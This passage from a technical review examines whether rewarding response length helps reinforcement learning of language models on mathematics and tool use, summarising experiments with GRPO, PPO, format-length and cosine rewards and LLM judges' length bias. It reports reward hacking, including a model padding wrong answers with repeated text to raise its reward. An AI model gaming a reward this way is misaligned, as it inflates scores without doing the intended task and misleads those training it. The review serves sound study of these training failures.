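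With this correction, the win rates were much closer together, at 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by human users, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Longer responses also tend to win more human votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, added length and three formatting features to the regression behind the site's rankings. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each of headers, bold text and lists. The leaderboard still includes this adjustment, known as style control, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced similar corrections for two other biases, including a tendency to vote for the response on the left.

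Newer language-model judges still seem to favour longer responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that when they ranked answers to medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher. The comparison controlled for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. It could not fully separate length from content, because a longer medical answer may also be more complete.

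*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's length bias as its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100 percentage points, and one that is equally accurate on both kinds of pair scores zero.

Style control doesn't always remove the advantage of a model that writes more. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, changing only the prompts and the reward. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an automated judge, the model trained on chat prompts with a reward model won 79.4% of its comparisons. The model trained on mathematics with an answer checker won 64.2% and wrote shorter responses. Style control lowered the win rates only slightly, to 77.0% and 62.8%, so differences in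 length and formatting explained little of the gap.

Applying the same correction to the 2023 experiment would show how much of the length-only model's 56% on WebGPT remains, but it could also overcorrect. LMSYS point out that a chain of thought may make a response both longer and better, in which case adjusting for length removes some of the real improvement. The same problem would arise in mathematics, where researchers want to measure the benefit of writing more.

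### What carries over to checked answers

If a length-only reward raised accuracy in mathematics, judges' bias toward long responses could not be the reason, because an answer checker gives no credit for detail or a thorough tone. The win rates from 2023 are weak evidence that such a gain would occur, since they may partly reflect qualities that a checker doesn't measure.

Truncation also matters more when a checker grades responses than when judges compare them. On Stack, responses averaged around 250 tokens under a limit of 256, and some of the published samples from standard PPO break off mid-sentence. The judges still preferred these models to the starting model. A checker would mark a mathematics response wrong if it stopped before the final answer.

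The extra text also serves a different purpose from a chain of thought. One WebGPT question was which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After standard PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then wrote well over a hundred words explaining its choice and discussing the other options. The answer came first, so the explanation could not have helped the model find it. In RLVR, the chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. Length could therefore help in mathematics even if it only pleased the judges in preference training.

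Yin and colleagues offer a more direct comparison because some of their runs used an answer checker. Their PPO runs raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%, whether the reward came from a checker or a reward model. The median response stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, compared with 466 before training, so these gains needed little or no extra length. However, MATH-500 is easier than the contest problems on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew long, and earlier Qwen models had memorized parts of MATH-500.

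Training for length can change more than length, so a length-only experiment in mathematics would need its own longest-of-eight baseline. To compute it, researchers would sample eight answers per problem from the untrained model and grade the longest. Longer attempts at the same problem tend to be wrong more often, so this baseline would probably score below the model's ordinary accuracy. If the length-only model scored above the baseline at a similar length, the training must have changed how the model uses its tokens.

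## Can a length reward stand in for checking the answer?

No published RLVR run appears to reward longer responses and nothing else. One published run used a reward based only on length, but it favoured short responses. The closest test of a reward for longer responses rewarded a valid answer format and a moderate length, without checking whether the answer was right.

### Rewarding only shortness

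Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, wanted to cut the needless text out of long chains of thought. They used GRPO with groups of eight to train two Qwen models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The reward was

$$r = \alpha\, c - \beta\,|L - L^*|$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the response's length. The target $L^*$ is the length of the shortest correct response in the group, or the group's average length if none is correct. The team set $\beta$ to 0.001 and tried values of 1 and 2 for $\alpha$.

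They then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. One version dropped the correctness term and took the shortest response in the group as the target, whether or not it was correct. That left a reward based on length alone, and training collapsed within 100 steps.

For example, suppose a group contains a wrong response of 1,000 tokens and two correct ones of 2,000 and 3,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the full reward sets the target at 2,000 and gives the three responses −1, 1 and 0. The length-only version sets the target at 1,000 and gives them 0, −1 and −2, so the wrong response gets the highest reward. The next group will probably contain an even shorter response, which lowers the target again, and nothing in the reward stops responses from shrinking until no solution is left.

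Another version also dropped the correctness term but kept the shortest correct response as the target. In the example, the scores would be −1, 0 and −1. Accuracy fluctuated drastically, but training did not collapse in the same way. This reward still depended on the answer check because only a correct response could set the target, and a response too short to contain a solution would rarely be correct.

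Shortening alone does not explain the collapse, because the full reward with $\alpha = 1$ shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to mathematics problems by 77.6% while its accuracy rose by 2.5%. The algorithm may have contributed, since *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that GRPO can collapse in ways that make it unreliable for training concise reasoning. Either way, the run is evidence that a reward for shortness cannot replace an answer check. It provides little evidence about a reward for length, which would push the model toward longer responses.

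### A reward for format and moderate length

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025, revised January 2026), Xin, Liu and colleagues looked for a way to train on mathematics problems without known answers. They compared three rewards. One, the correctness reward, gave 1 for an answer that matched the known solution. Another, the format-only reward, gave 1 if the response contained a boxed expression that was valid mathematics, as checked with the algebra software SymPy. A boxed 3/2 passed even if the correct answer was 7, while an empty box or a boxed "x +* 2" failed.

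The third reward, format-length, added a score for length. If $x$ is the response's length divided by the maximum length, and $p$ is the point where the score peaks, then

$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x - p}{1 - p}\right)^2 & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The default was $p = 0.5$. A response with a valid format received $1 + R_l$. One with an invalid format received $R_l$ if that was negative and 0 otherwise, so a good length could never earn a positive reward without a valid format. The table uses the training limit on responses, 3,072 tokens, as the maximum length.

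| Length | Length score | Total reward, valid format | Total reward, invalid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 tokens (a quarter) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1,536 tokens (half) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2,304 tokens (three quarters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3,072 tokens (the limit) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The score falls faster above the peak than below it. A truncated response without a box gets −1, compared with 0 under either of the other rewards. So this reward encourages short responses to grow and discourages responses from reaching the limit.

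The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score had risen so much with random rewards. Xin and colleagues trained it using GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a KL coefficient of 0.001. They used two training sets: 17,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a competition-heavy collection, and the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They tested the model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which comes from an easier contest than AIME. The model answered each test problem once with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token.

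### How much did length add?

After training on DeepScaleR, the format-length model averaged 56.8% on the three benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for the correctness model and 51.6% for the format-only model. The untrained model averaged 36.6%. Training on format alone therefore produced 15.0 of the 20.2 points that the format-length model gained, and the length score can account for at most the remaining 5.2.

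Xin and colleagues repeated the comparison on other models, including Qwen models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, a Llama model with extra mathematical training (OctoThinker-8B), and specialized mathematics models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

| Model | Format-only | Format-length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6 | 56.8 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.0 | 43.5 | +2.5 |
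| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 62.6 | 62.7 | +0.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 30.4 | 35.7 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 13.2 | 13.7 | +0.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 27.7 | 31.8 | +4.1 |

All six differences are positive, which would happen about once in 64 tries if length made no difference and each result were an independent coin toss. But the runs share the same test problems, so they are not fully independent, and two of the differences are half a point or less. The 72B model's loss on AMC cancelled out its gains on the other two benchmarks.

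The averages also give a few problems a lot of weight. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark and 1.1 points on the three-benchmark average. One AMC problem moves the average by 0.4 points, and one MATH-500 problem moves it by less than 0.1. DeepSeek-Math-7B's gain of 0.5 points is less than half the effect of one AIME problem.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepScaleR, the 5.2-point gain corresponds to two more AIME problems, four more AMC problems and 21 more MATH-500 problems. The MATH-500 result is the most informative because that benchmark has the most problems, but its 4.2-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem might give a firmer result, but neither method accounts for variation between training runs with different seeds.

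When the same model trained on the MATH problems instead, the format-length average was 4.9 points above the format-only average. Four AIME problems account for 4.4 of those points. The format-length model solved one more problem on each of MATH-500 and AMC.

That run also produced the paper's best-known result, 40.0% on AIME 2024, which appeared in the 2025 abstract. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* instead reports the DeepScaleR result of 33.3%, a difference of two problems. It also makes the more careful general claim that format and length rewards recover more than 90% of the performance of training on known answers and sometimes exceed it.

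Whether format-length rewards outperform correctness rewards depends on which correctness-trained model is used for comparison. Xin and colleagues tested two outside models trained from the same base model with answer checks. SimpleRL-Zero-7B averaged 53.3%, close to Xin and colleagues' own correctness-trained model, but Oat-Zero-7B averaged 60.0%, higher than the format-length model.

### What the format reward fixed

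Much of the gain from format came from fixing the model's frequent failure to present its answer properly. Early in training, the longest repeated passage took up a large share of many responses, mainly because the model wrote one answer box after another. This stopped within 15 steps. More than 85% of the total improvement in accuracy came in those steps, when the format-only and correctness runs were almost indistinguishable.

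In a separate comparison, Xin and colleagues sampled responses instead of using greedy decoding. Format-only training raised the share of MATH-500 answers in a valid format from 87.3% to 96.3%, and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. These gains of 9.0 and 8.4 points are roughly what one would expect if the model had already been solving the additional problems but losing credit for badly formatted answers.

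This repair did not require reinforcement learning. The researchers repeatedly sampled responses from the model, kept only those with a valid format and trained the model to imitate them. The model reached 71.3% accuracy, about the same as with the format reward. Imitating worked solutions written in advance lowered accuracy to 51.3%, so it seems to have mattered that the examples came from the model itself.

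The untrained model's score on MATH-500 also depended heavily on the decoding method. It was 61.7% with random sampling but only 50.8% with greedy decoding, which is the baseline for the main results. About 11 of the 26 points that the format-length model gained could therefore have come from a change in decoding, without any training.

Results also vary between laboratories by more than the length effect. Format-only training raised this model's MATH-500 score by 21.8 points here, while a similar reward for boxed answers raised it by 13.8 points in experiments by Shao and colleagues. That 8-point gap is nearly twice the 4.2-point difference between the format-length and format-only models, although the rewards and prompts were not identical.

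### A control that stops learning

The difference between the format-length and format-only scores does not isolate the effect of length, because the two runs also differed in how much they learned after the first few dozen steps.

Once the model has learned the format, most groups contain eight validly formatted responses. The format-only reward gives all eight the same score, so these groups produce no update. At a format accuracy of 96.3%, about three quarters of groups would contain no format errors if errors were spread evenly across responses, and more would if errors clustered on hard problems. This would explain why the format-only model's accuracy barely improved in the more than 100 steps after step 15.

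Under the format-length reward, the same groups still produce updates because their responses differ in length. The responses in each group have the same format score, so their advantages depend only on length. This makes the format-length run the closest published approximation to the missing experiment, although it starts from a model that has learned the format, and its reward favors a moderate length instead of the greatest length.

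But the comparison is now between a policy that keeps updating and one that has nearly stopped. The random-reward runs showed that continued updates alone can raise accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A fairer control would have added a random score to the format reward, so that both runs kept updating and only one favoured a particular length. Without that run, the effect of the length score on the 5.2 points can't be separated from the effect of continued training.

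The gains on OctoThinker-8B and Mathstral-7B are some evidence that continued training is not the whole explanation, because random rewards mostly failed to help models outside the Qwen family. It could still be, since random rewards did help an OLMo model shortly after it had trained on more selective data, and OctoThinker also had an extra stage of training on selected mathematical text.

### Accuracy rose while responses got shorter

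In the correctness run on DeepScaleR, average response length fell throughout training while average accuracy rose from 36.6% to 53.0%. Length also fell throughout the format-only run. With the format-length reward, length fell for the first 30 steps, then rose until about step 100. Most of the improvement in all three runs therefore came while responses were getting shorter.

This is the reverse of the pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it shows that training with an answer check can greatly improve accuracy without making responses longer. However, part of the lost length was repeated answer boxes, not reasoning, so the amount of useful reasoning may have stayed the same or even grown. The 3,072-token limit also left little room for responses to grow as DeepSeek-AI's did.

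The pattern also appears outside this training recipe. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B before and after RLVR and found no substantial change in average response length. Correct responses were shorter than wrong ones, even among problems of similar difficulty, so hard problems needing longer answers and causing more failures do not fully explain the difference.

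### Deeper reasoning or a workable length?

In the final stages of the format-length run, responses grew by 14.0% on average and accuracy rose by 10.5%. Xin and colleagues interpret this growth as deeper reasoning, with length acting as a proxy for the reasoning's complexity. On MATH-500, responses grew most on the hardest problems, and the format-length model ended up outperforming the correctness model at every difficulty level.

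They also counted words they associate with reflection, such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively". These became much more common in the format-length run, again mostly on hard problems, but levelled off in the correctness run. The count is a loose measure of reasoning, because it also includes "but", "since" and "step".

One example shows how extra text can help a model reach the correct answer. Someone has seven bags with equal numbers of coins, finds another bag containing 53, and can then redistribute all the coins evenly among the eight bags. The total is now more than 200, and the problem asks for the smallest possible number of coins before the find. The format-length model works out that each original bag could hold 5, 13, 21, 29 coins and so on, and tests these values in turn, using more tokens for each test. With 21 coins per bag the total is exactly 200, which is too few, so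 the model tries 29 and correctly answers 203. The correctness model got this problem wrong.

In another example, a longer response did not lead to the right answer. Two dog walkers, with 16 and 12 dogs, are paid per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if the first took on $4x$ more dogs or if $x$ of the second's dogs moved to the first. The model should have set the two new ratios equal to each other, which gives $x = 5$. Instead, it set each of them equal to the current ratio and got $x = 0$, which the problem rules out. It then wrote that it would solve the equation "step by step again", and repeated the same algebra several times, getting zero each time. Every repetition lengthened the response and added to the count of "reflective" words. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit a length reward in this way, though they found that repetition stayed low across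 MATH-500 after the first 15 steps.

A simpler explanation for the average gain is that the length score may mainly keep responses long enough to hold a solution and short enough to finish before the token limit. The limit greatly affects accuracy for some models. Xin and colleagues quote earlier results in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which writes long chains of thought, averaged 32.1% on the three benchmarks with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 63.3% when the same model had a limit of about 8,000.

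Moving the peak of the length score to either extreme made training fail, which fits this explanation. With $p = 1.0$, the score rises up to the token limit and no longer penalizes truncation. With $p = 0.1$, it peaks at about 307 tokens, which leaves little room for a competition solution. Xin and colleagues attribute the failure at $p = 1.0$ to truncation and the one at $p = 0.1$ to too little exploration. When they tried a bonus proportional to length, many responses also hit the limit. If length by itself improved reasoning, raising the target should have kept helping as long as the model could finish its responses. The failure at $p = 1.0$ cannot test this because the target equals the limit. A run with the same 1,536-token target and a much higher limit would better distinguish the two explanations. If its accuracy still beat the format-only run by as much, avoiding truncation could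 not be the reason.

The length score may also contain some information about correctness, even though it never uses the answer. Because wrong responses tend to be longer, a reward that marks down the longest responses in each group would mark down wrong answers more often than right ones, as an unreliable answer checker would. Below its peak at 1,536 tokens, the score favours longer responses, so it could have the opposite effect there. The net result depends on how many responses fall on each side of the peak.

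### Did the models learn to solve new problems?

Xin and colleagues also measured pass@64, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 64 sampled responses is correct. It indicates which problems a model can solve, even if it usually fails them.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Correctness | Format-only | Format-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| MATH-500 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
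| AMC 2023 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 92.8 |

The format-length and format-only models solved the same number of AIME problems, and the format-length model solved two more on MATH-500 and one more on AMC. The length score may therefore have made the model more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt, but it hardly changed which problems the model could solve at all. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer responses gave the model new reasoning abilities. MATH-500 and AMC left little room for improvement, since the untrained model already scored above 90% on both. On AIME, where there was more room, the correctness model solved two more problems than either of the other models.

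Xin and colleagues conclude that training with these rewards brings out abilities the model already has, and they expect little benefit for a model without them. This also limits what the experiment can show about length, because a model that already knows how to solve a problem may need only a proper format and enough tokens to finish, while one learning a new method might need many more.

Memorized test questions could explain some of the results on the main benchmarks, so the revised paper adds three that its authors consider uncontaminated.

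| Training | AIME 2025 | MinervaMath | LiveMathBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Correctness | 16.7 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 16.3 |
| Format-only | 16.7 | 16.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Format-length | 23.3 | 23.2 | 10.0 | 18.8 |

The format-length model scored 4.2 points higher on average than the format-only model, close to the 5.2-point gap on the older benchmarks, so memorization probably does not explain the gain. The AIME difference is again only two problems. On LiveMathBench, the format-length model did slightly worse than the format-only model and five points worse than the model rewarded for correctness. The 7.0-point gain on MinervaMath, a set of university-level problems, is about two standard errors and is the study's best single piece of evidence for the length score. MinervaMath dates from 2022, so the model could have seen it before, but its score of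 7.4% before reinforcement learning gives no sign that it had memorized the answers.

The model also improved on tasks unlike its training problems. After training only on mathematics, it correctly predicted the output of 57.6% of the programs in the CRUX-O test, more than either the untrained model or the correctness model. Memorized mathematics answers could not have helped it predict program outputs, but more orderly responses could have.

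Length is also hard to separate from other changes in newer work that does check answers. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) introduces a method that gives some tokens in a response more credit than others. Models trained with it score higher and write longer answers than models trained with ordinary GRPO. The two largest gains were over GRPO models whose answers were unusually short, averaging 652 and 831 tokens under a limit of 10,240. The developers accept that part of the improvement may come from avoiding very short answers, and that measuring this part would require a GRPO baseline of matched length or one trained for longer.

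## Does a length bonus on top of a correctness reward raise accuracy?

In most published experiments, adding a length bonus made responses longer without making them more accurate. In mathematics it often lowered accuracy, and much of the loss may have come from responses that hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

Chen and colleagues, who trained STILL-3-Zero-32B, tried the simplest version. Their reward was

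$$r = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + c$$

where $L$ is the response's length, $L_{\max}$ is the limit, and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bonus can never exceed 1, while a correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one. A correct response therefore never scores below a wrong one, however short it is. That sounds like a safe design, but GRPO compares a response only with the others in its group.

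### When correctness cancels out

Suppose a group has four responses and the limit is 8,000 tokens. The longest response hits the limit, so it has no answer and counts as wrong. The table compares two cases, one where the other three responses are also wrong and one where the two shortest are right.

| Length | Reward, all wrong | Advantage, all wrong | Reward, two right | Advantage, two right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
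| 2,000 | −0.75 | −1.34 | 1.25 | +0.82 |
| 4,000 | −0.50 | −0.45 | 1.50 | +1.15 |
| 6,000 | −0.25 | +0.45 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| 8,000 (cut off) | 0 | +1.34 | 0 | −0.82 |

When two of the four responses are right, correctness determines the sign of every advantage and length only adjusts the size. When all four are wrong, each gets the same −1 for correctness, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group average. The advantages are then the same as under a length-only reward, and the response that never gave an answer gets the largest one. The same cancellation would occur if all four were correct, and the longest response would be favoured.

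When a model's responses to a question are all wrong or all correct, as is common for very hard or very easy questions, only the length bonus separates them, so a run with this bonus is partly a length-only run. Truncation can also lead to more truncation. Each response that hits the limit counts as wrong, which makes all-wrong groups more common, and in those groups the longest response gets the highest reward.

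The bonus can favour writing until the length limit cuts the model off, even on questions the model sometimes solves. If the model answers at a quarter of the limit and is right with probability $p$, its average reward is $2p - 0.75$. If it runs to the limit, its reward is 0, which is higher whenever $p$ is below 37.5%. Many competition problems are that hard for a small model.

### Five ways to encourage length

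Chen and colleagues compared this bonus with four other methods. Two of them left the reward alone and changed which responses the model learned from. The team worried that ordinary training would teach the model to be brief, because correct responses tend to be shorter than wrong ones. Question selection used only questions for which the correct responses were longer on average than the wrong ones. Response selection trained on the longest correct response and the shortest wrong one, using only questions where that correct response was longer.

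Another method masked truncated responses, leaving them out of training so that the model was not penalized for reaching the length limit. The last method replaced the length bonus with a bonus for words that suggest reasoning ("however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively"). This bonus rose in proportion to the number of such words, up to a maximum of 1 point at 20 words.

All five methods made responses longer. The length bonus lengthened them most, and masking had a fairly small effect. Accuracy on the training questions suffered under every method except the bonus for reasoning words. In some runs, accuracy stagnated while length kept growing. The researchers read samples and found that fewer responses finished as length increased.

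They took this as evidence that length is a consequence of better performance and not a cause, and argued that length should grow out of the model's own exploration. The experiments support a narrower claim, that encouraging length under a fixed limit is a poor way to raise accuracy. Truncation alone could have produced the losses. If 60% of finished responses are right and the share that finish drops from 95% to 75%, accuracy falls from 57% to 45% with no change in how well the model reasons.

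One useful test would be to let the trained models continue their unfinished responses under a much higher length limit. If accuracy recovered and passed that of an ordinary run, the extra length would have been useful. Scoring only the finished responses would not be enough to show this, because those probably come from easier questions.

The two selection methods used only groups that contained both right and wrong answers, and their reward had no length term, so length alone could never decide an update. Accuracy still suffered. Favouring longer correct answers was apparently enough to hurt it, although these methods also discarded most of the sampled responses, which could have slowed learning.

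The bonus for reasoning words is the exception, but it did not clearly show a benefit either. Its cap may have mattered more than which words it rewarded, since a response earned no further bonus after 20 of them. The result does show that responses can get longer without losing accuracy.

### Truncation in a rerun

Xin and colleagues tested the linear bonus again as a comparison for their format-length reward. Responses grew sharply longer, and by step 54 the token limit (usually 3,072 in their experiments) was cutting off 52.9% of them. Even if every finished response had been correct, accuracy on those questions would have been only 47.1%.

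The format-length reward still worked when its peak was moved from the default of half the maximum length to 80%. The model averaged 57.4% on the three main benchmarks with the later peak, compared with 56.8% at the default. This difference of 0.6 points is too small to count as a benefit of longer responses.

Raising the token limit would not fix the linear bonus, because the bonus keeps growing with length up to whatever limit the experimenter sets. A fairer test would use a bonus that stops growing well below that limit.

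### A capped bonus for tool use

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, used a bonus with such a cap. They trained models to use tools, which means choosing a function from a list, such as one that finds film showings, and filling in its parameters. Their reward gave up to 1 point for format and between −3 and 3 points for matching the correct function calls. The length bonus was

$$\min\left(\frac{L_{\text{think}}}{512},\ 1\right)$$

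where $L_{\text{think}}$ is the length of the reasoning section. Before training, the models rarely wrote more than half of the 512-token target. In another version the target grew steadily during training, from 512 to 1,024.

The team used GRPO with four responses per question and no KL penalty. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark that includes single calls, multi-step conversations, and requests that no available tool suits. The table gives overall accuracy in percent.

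| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| No length bonus | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Fixed target | 33.2 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Growing target | 28.5 | 48.2 | 43.2 |

The bonuses generally lengthened the reasoning, most clearly in the Qwen models. The smallest model lost 13 points with the fixed target and almost 18 with the growing one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost four to five points with either target. Llama's score moved by about a point in each direction, which could easily be chance.

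Truncation is a less likely explanation here, because neither bonus rewarded reasoning beyond about a thousand tokens. Qian and colleagues attribute the lower scores to overthinking. The smallest model's scores fell unevenly. With the fixed target, its score for recognizing that no tool was suitable fell from 56.4% to 4.5%, so it tried to use an irrelevant tool almost every time. Its score on a basic test of writing the right call fell only from 78.0% to 70.6%. The bonus seems to have damaged this one judgement much more than the model's general ability, though it is unclear why longer reasoning would do that.

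These results are good evidence that extra length does not help by default. They are weaker evidence about mathematics, because a competition problem can require several attempts, while choosing a function and copying a date into it may take only a few sentences of thought.

### Rewarding length when the answer is wrong

A correctness reward can make responses grow to the length limit even without a length bonus. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained both models with PPO, giving 1 point for a correct answer. Both models' responses grew until they filled the 16,000-token window, which also held the question, and training accuracy eventually dropped to nearly zero.

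To control this growth, the team designed a reward that treats length differently depending on the answer. A correct response earns more if it is short, and a wrong one loses less if it is long. The idea is that a model should be brief when it knows the answer and keep thinking when it doesn't. Between the two ends, the reward follows a cosine curve:

$$r = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

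$r_0$ is the reward for a response of zero length, and $r_L$ is the value the reward approaches as the response nears the length limit. In the main runs, $r_0$ was 2 and $r_L$ was 1 for correct answers, while $r_0$ was −10 and $r_L$ was 0 for wrong ones. A response that reached the limit got −10. With a limit of 14,336 tokens per response, the rewards were as follows.

| Length | Correct | Wrong |
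|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens (a quarter) | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens (half) | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens (three quarters) | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10 | −10 |

With the cosine reward, Llama's response length and training accuracy became much steadier, and it did better on the test benchmarks than with the plain reward. But truncation was hurting the plain run's results, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of letting the model finish its responses. The cosine reward may have helped as much by restraining length as by encouraging it.

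The full recipe, which also included a penalty for repetition, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.1% after imitation to 59.4% for Llama, and from 84.0% to 85.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yeo and colleagues give no result for Qwen with the plain reward because that run collapsed. There was no stable run that rewarded only correctness, so the results can't show how much of either gain came from the treatment of length.

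Another version of the reward reversed the slope for correct answers, so a correct response earned between 0 and 10 points, rising with length. A wrong response earned nothing at any length below the limit. Only correct answers could earn the length bonus, which should rule out padding a wrong answer to gain points. Length still grew explosively, and test performance suffered because the model became less able to stop within the window.

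Longer context windows did not steadily improve performance either. The team trained Llama with the cosine reward and windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of training samples each time. The 8,000-token model beat the 4,000-token one, as they expected, but it also beat the 16,000-token one. They suspect that a model needs more training to make use of a longer window. If so, a short training run with a long window could underestimate how much length can help.

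### Repetition as a way to earn the reward

With enough training, the cosine reward also led Llama to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving the problem. The model used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches.

This is partly because, for any increase in length below the limit, a wrong response gains ten times as much reward as a correct one loses. If the extra tokens don't affect the answer, longer responses still earn more on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 10/11, or about 91%. The model could therefore raise its expected reward on nearly every question that was not easy by adding useless text. Yeo and colleagues found that the upward pressure on length, and the repetition it caused, were greater when training accuracy was low.

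To address this, they looked for any run of 40 tokens that had already appeared in the response and subtracted 0.05 at each token of the repeat. They penalized the repeated tokens individually because a single deduction for the whole response would give the model less information about what it had done wrong. They also discounted the penalty so that it fell mainly on the text just before and during the repetition, rather than on sound reasoning much earlier.

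With this penalty, responses got shorter and test performance improved, so at least some of the length that the cosine reward had produced was useless or harmful.

Discounting the correctness reward in the same way made the model write "alternatively" more often, but it also made the model abandon approaches too quickly. With the strongest discount, its MATH-500 accuracy was 47.9%, below the 50.4% it had before reinforcement learning. This is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' word bonus too, since a model can use more reasoning words without reasoning better.

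*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls repetition the classic form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. It attributes the problem to bonuses for surface features combined with a weak KL penalty. It recommends a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, a repetition penalty, and a reward that discourages overly long responses. Yeo and colleagues saw repetition with a coefficient of 0.01, so a KL penalty of that size is not always enough, although coefficients are hard to compare between algorithms.

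Length growth under the cosine reward also doesn't show by itself that reasoning improved. The reward scores longer wrong answers higher than shorter ones, so responses would be expected to grow either way. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which used this reward to train a medical model, interpreted the gradual increase in length as a sign of more thorough reasoning.

### More selective rewards

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence for rewarding length. It compares a model trained with a length incentive against one trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. Another language model turned 40 responses to AIME problems into diagrams of the reasoning steps. With the incentive, the longest path through the diagram averaged 14.75 steps, compared with 13.8 without it, and the reasoning branched more.

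In one example, the GSPO model followed a single line of argument. The model with the length incentive tried a second approach using polar coordinates, checked its work, found a calculation error and reached the correct answer of 540. Chen and colleagues hoped for this kind of useful length but did not get it. The averages are weaker evidence than the example because longer responses have room for more steps, so a 7% increase in depth could appear even if the added steps seldom changed the answer.

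*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) proposes rewarding length only where it seems to help. During GRPO training, the method estimates from the sampled responses whether longer reasoning improves accuracy on each question, then rewards longer responses, rewards shorter ones, or ignores length accordingly. This avoids pushing responses towards the length limit on every question where all the samples are wrong. The estimate is still a correlation among sampled responses, so length can seem to help when the gain comes from a good solution method that takes many tokens.

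A bonus can also lengthen responses without directly favouring length. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gave correct responses extra reward for being far from the average length, whether longer or shorter. Average length grew to between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens with the bonus and fell to about 1,000 without it. The bonus was intended to make responses more varied, because they had become very similar without it. A gain in accuracy from such a reward could come from that variety rather than from the added tokens.

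When the length limit leaves plenty of room, models that write more can also be more accurate. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports correlations between average length and accuracy of 0.87 across ten training runs of a MiniCPM model and 0.97 across six of a Qwen model. The runs that used its token-credit method were among the longest. On MiniCPM, the method's lead over GRPO grew from 6.5 points with one attempt per problem to 13.8 with 32, so the method did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve within 32 tries. According to the paper, these correlations cannot show whether the method raised accuracy by lengthening the reasoning, whether better training led to longer reasoning, or whether a single change in the policy caused both.

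## How does dividing the loss by response length bias training?

The original GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so length can affect training even when the reward ignores it. It follows directly from the formula that each token in a longer response gets less weight. Liu and colleagues argue that the division also makes responses longer on average, but this is less certain.

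### The GRPO objective

GRPO adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

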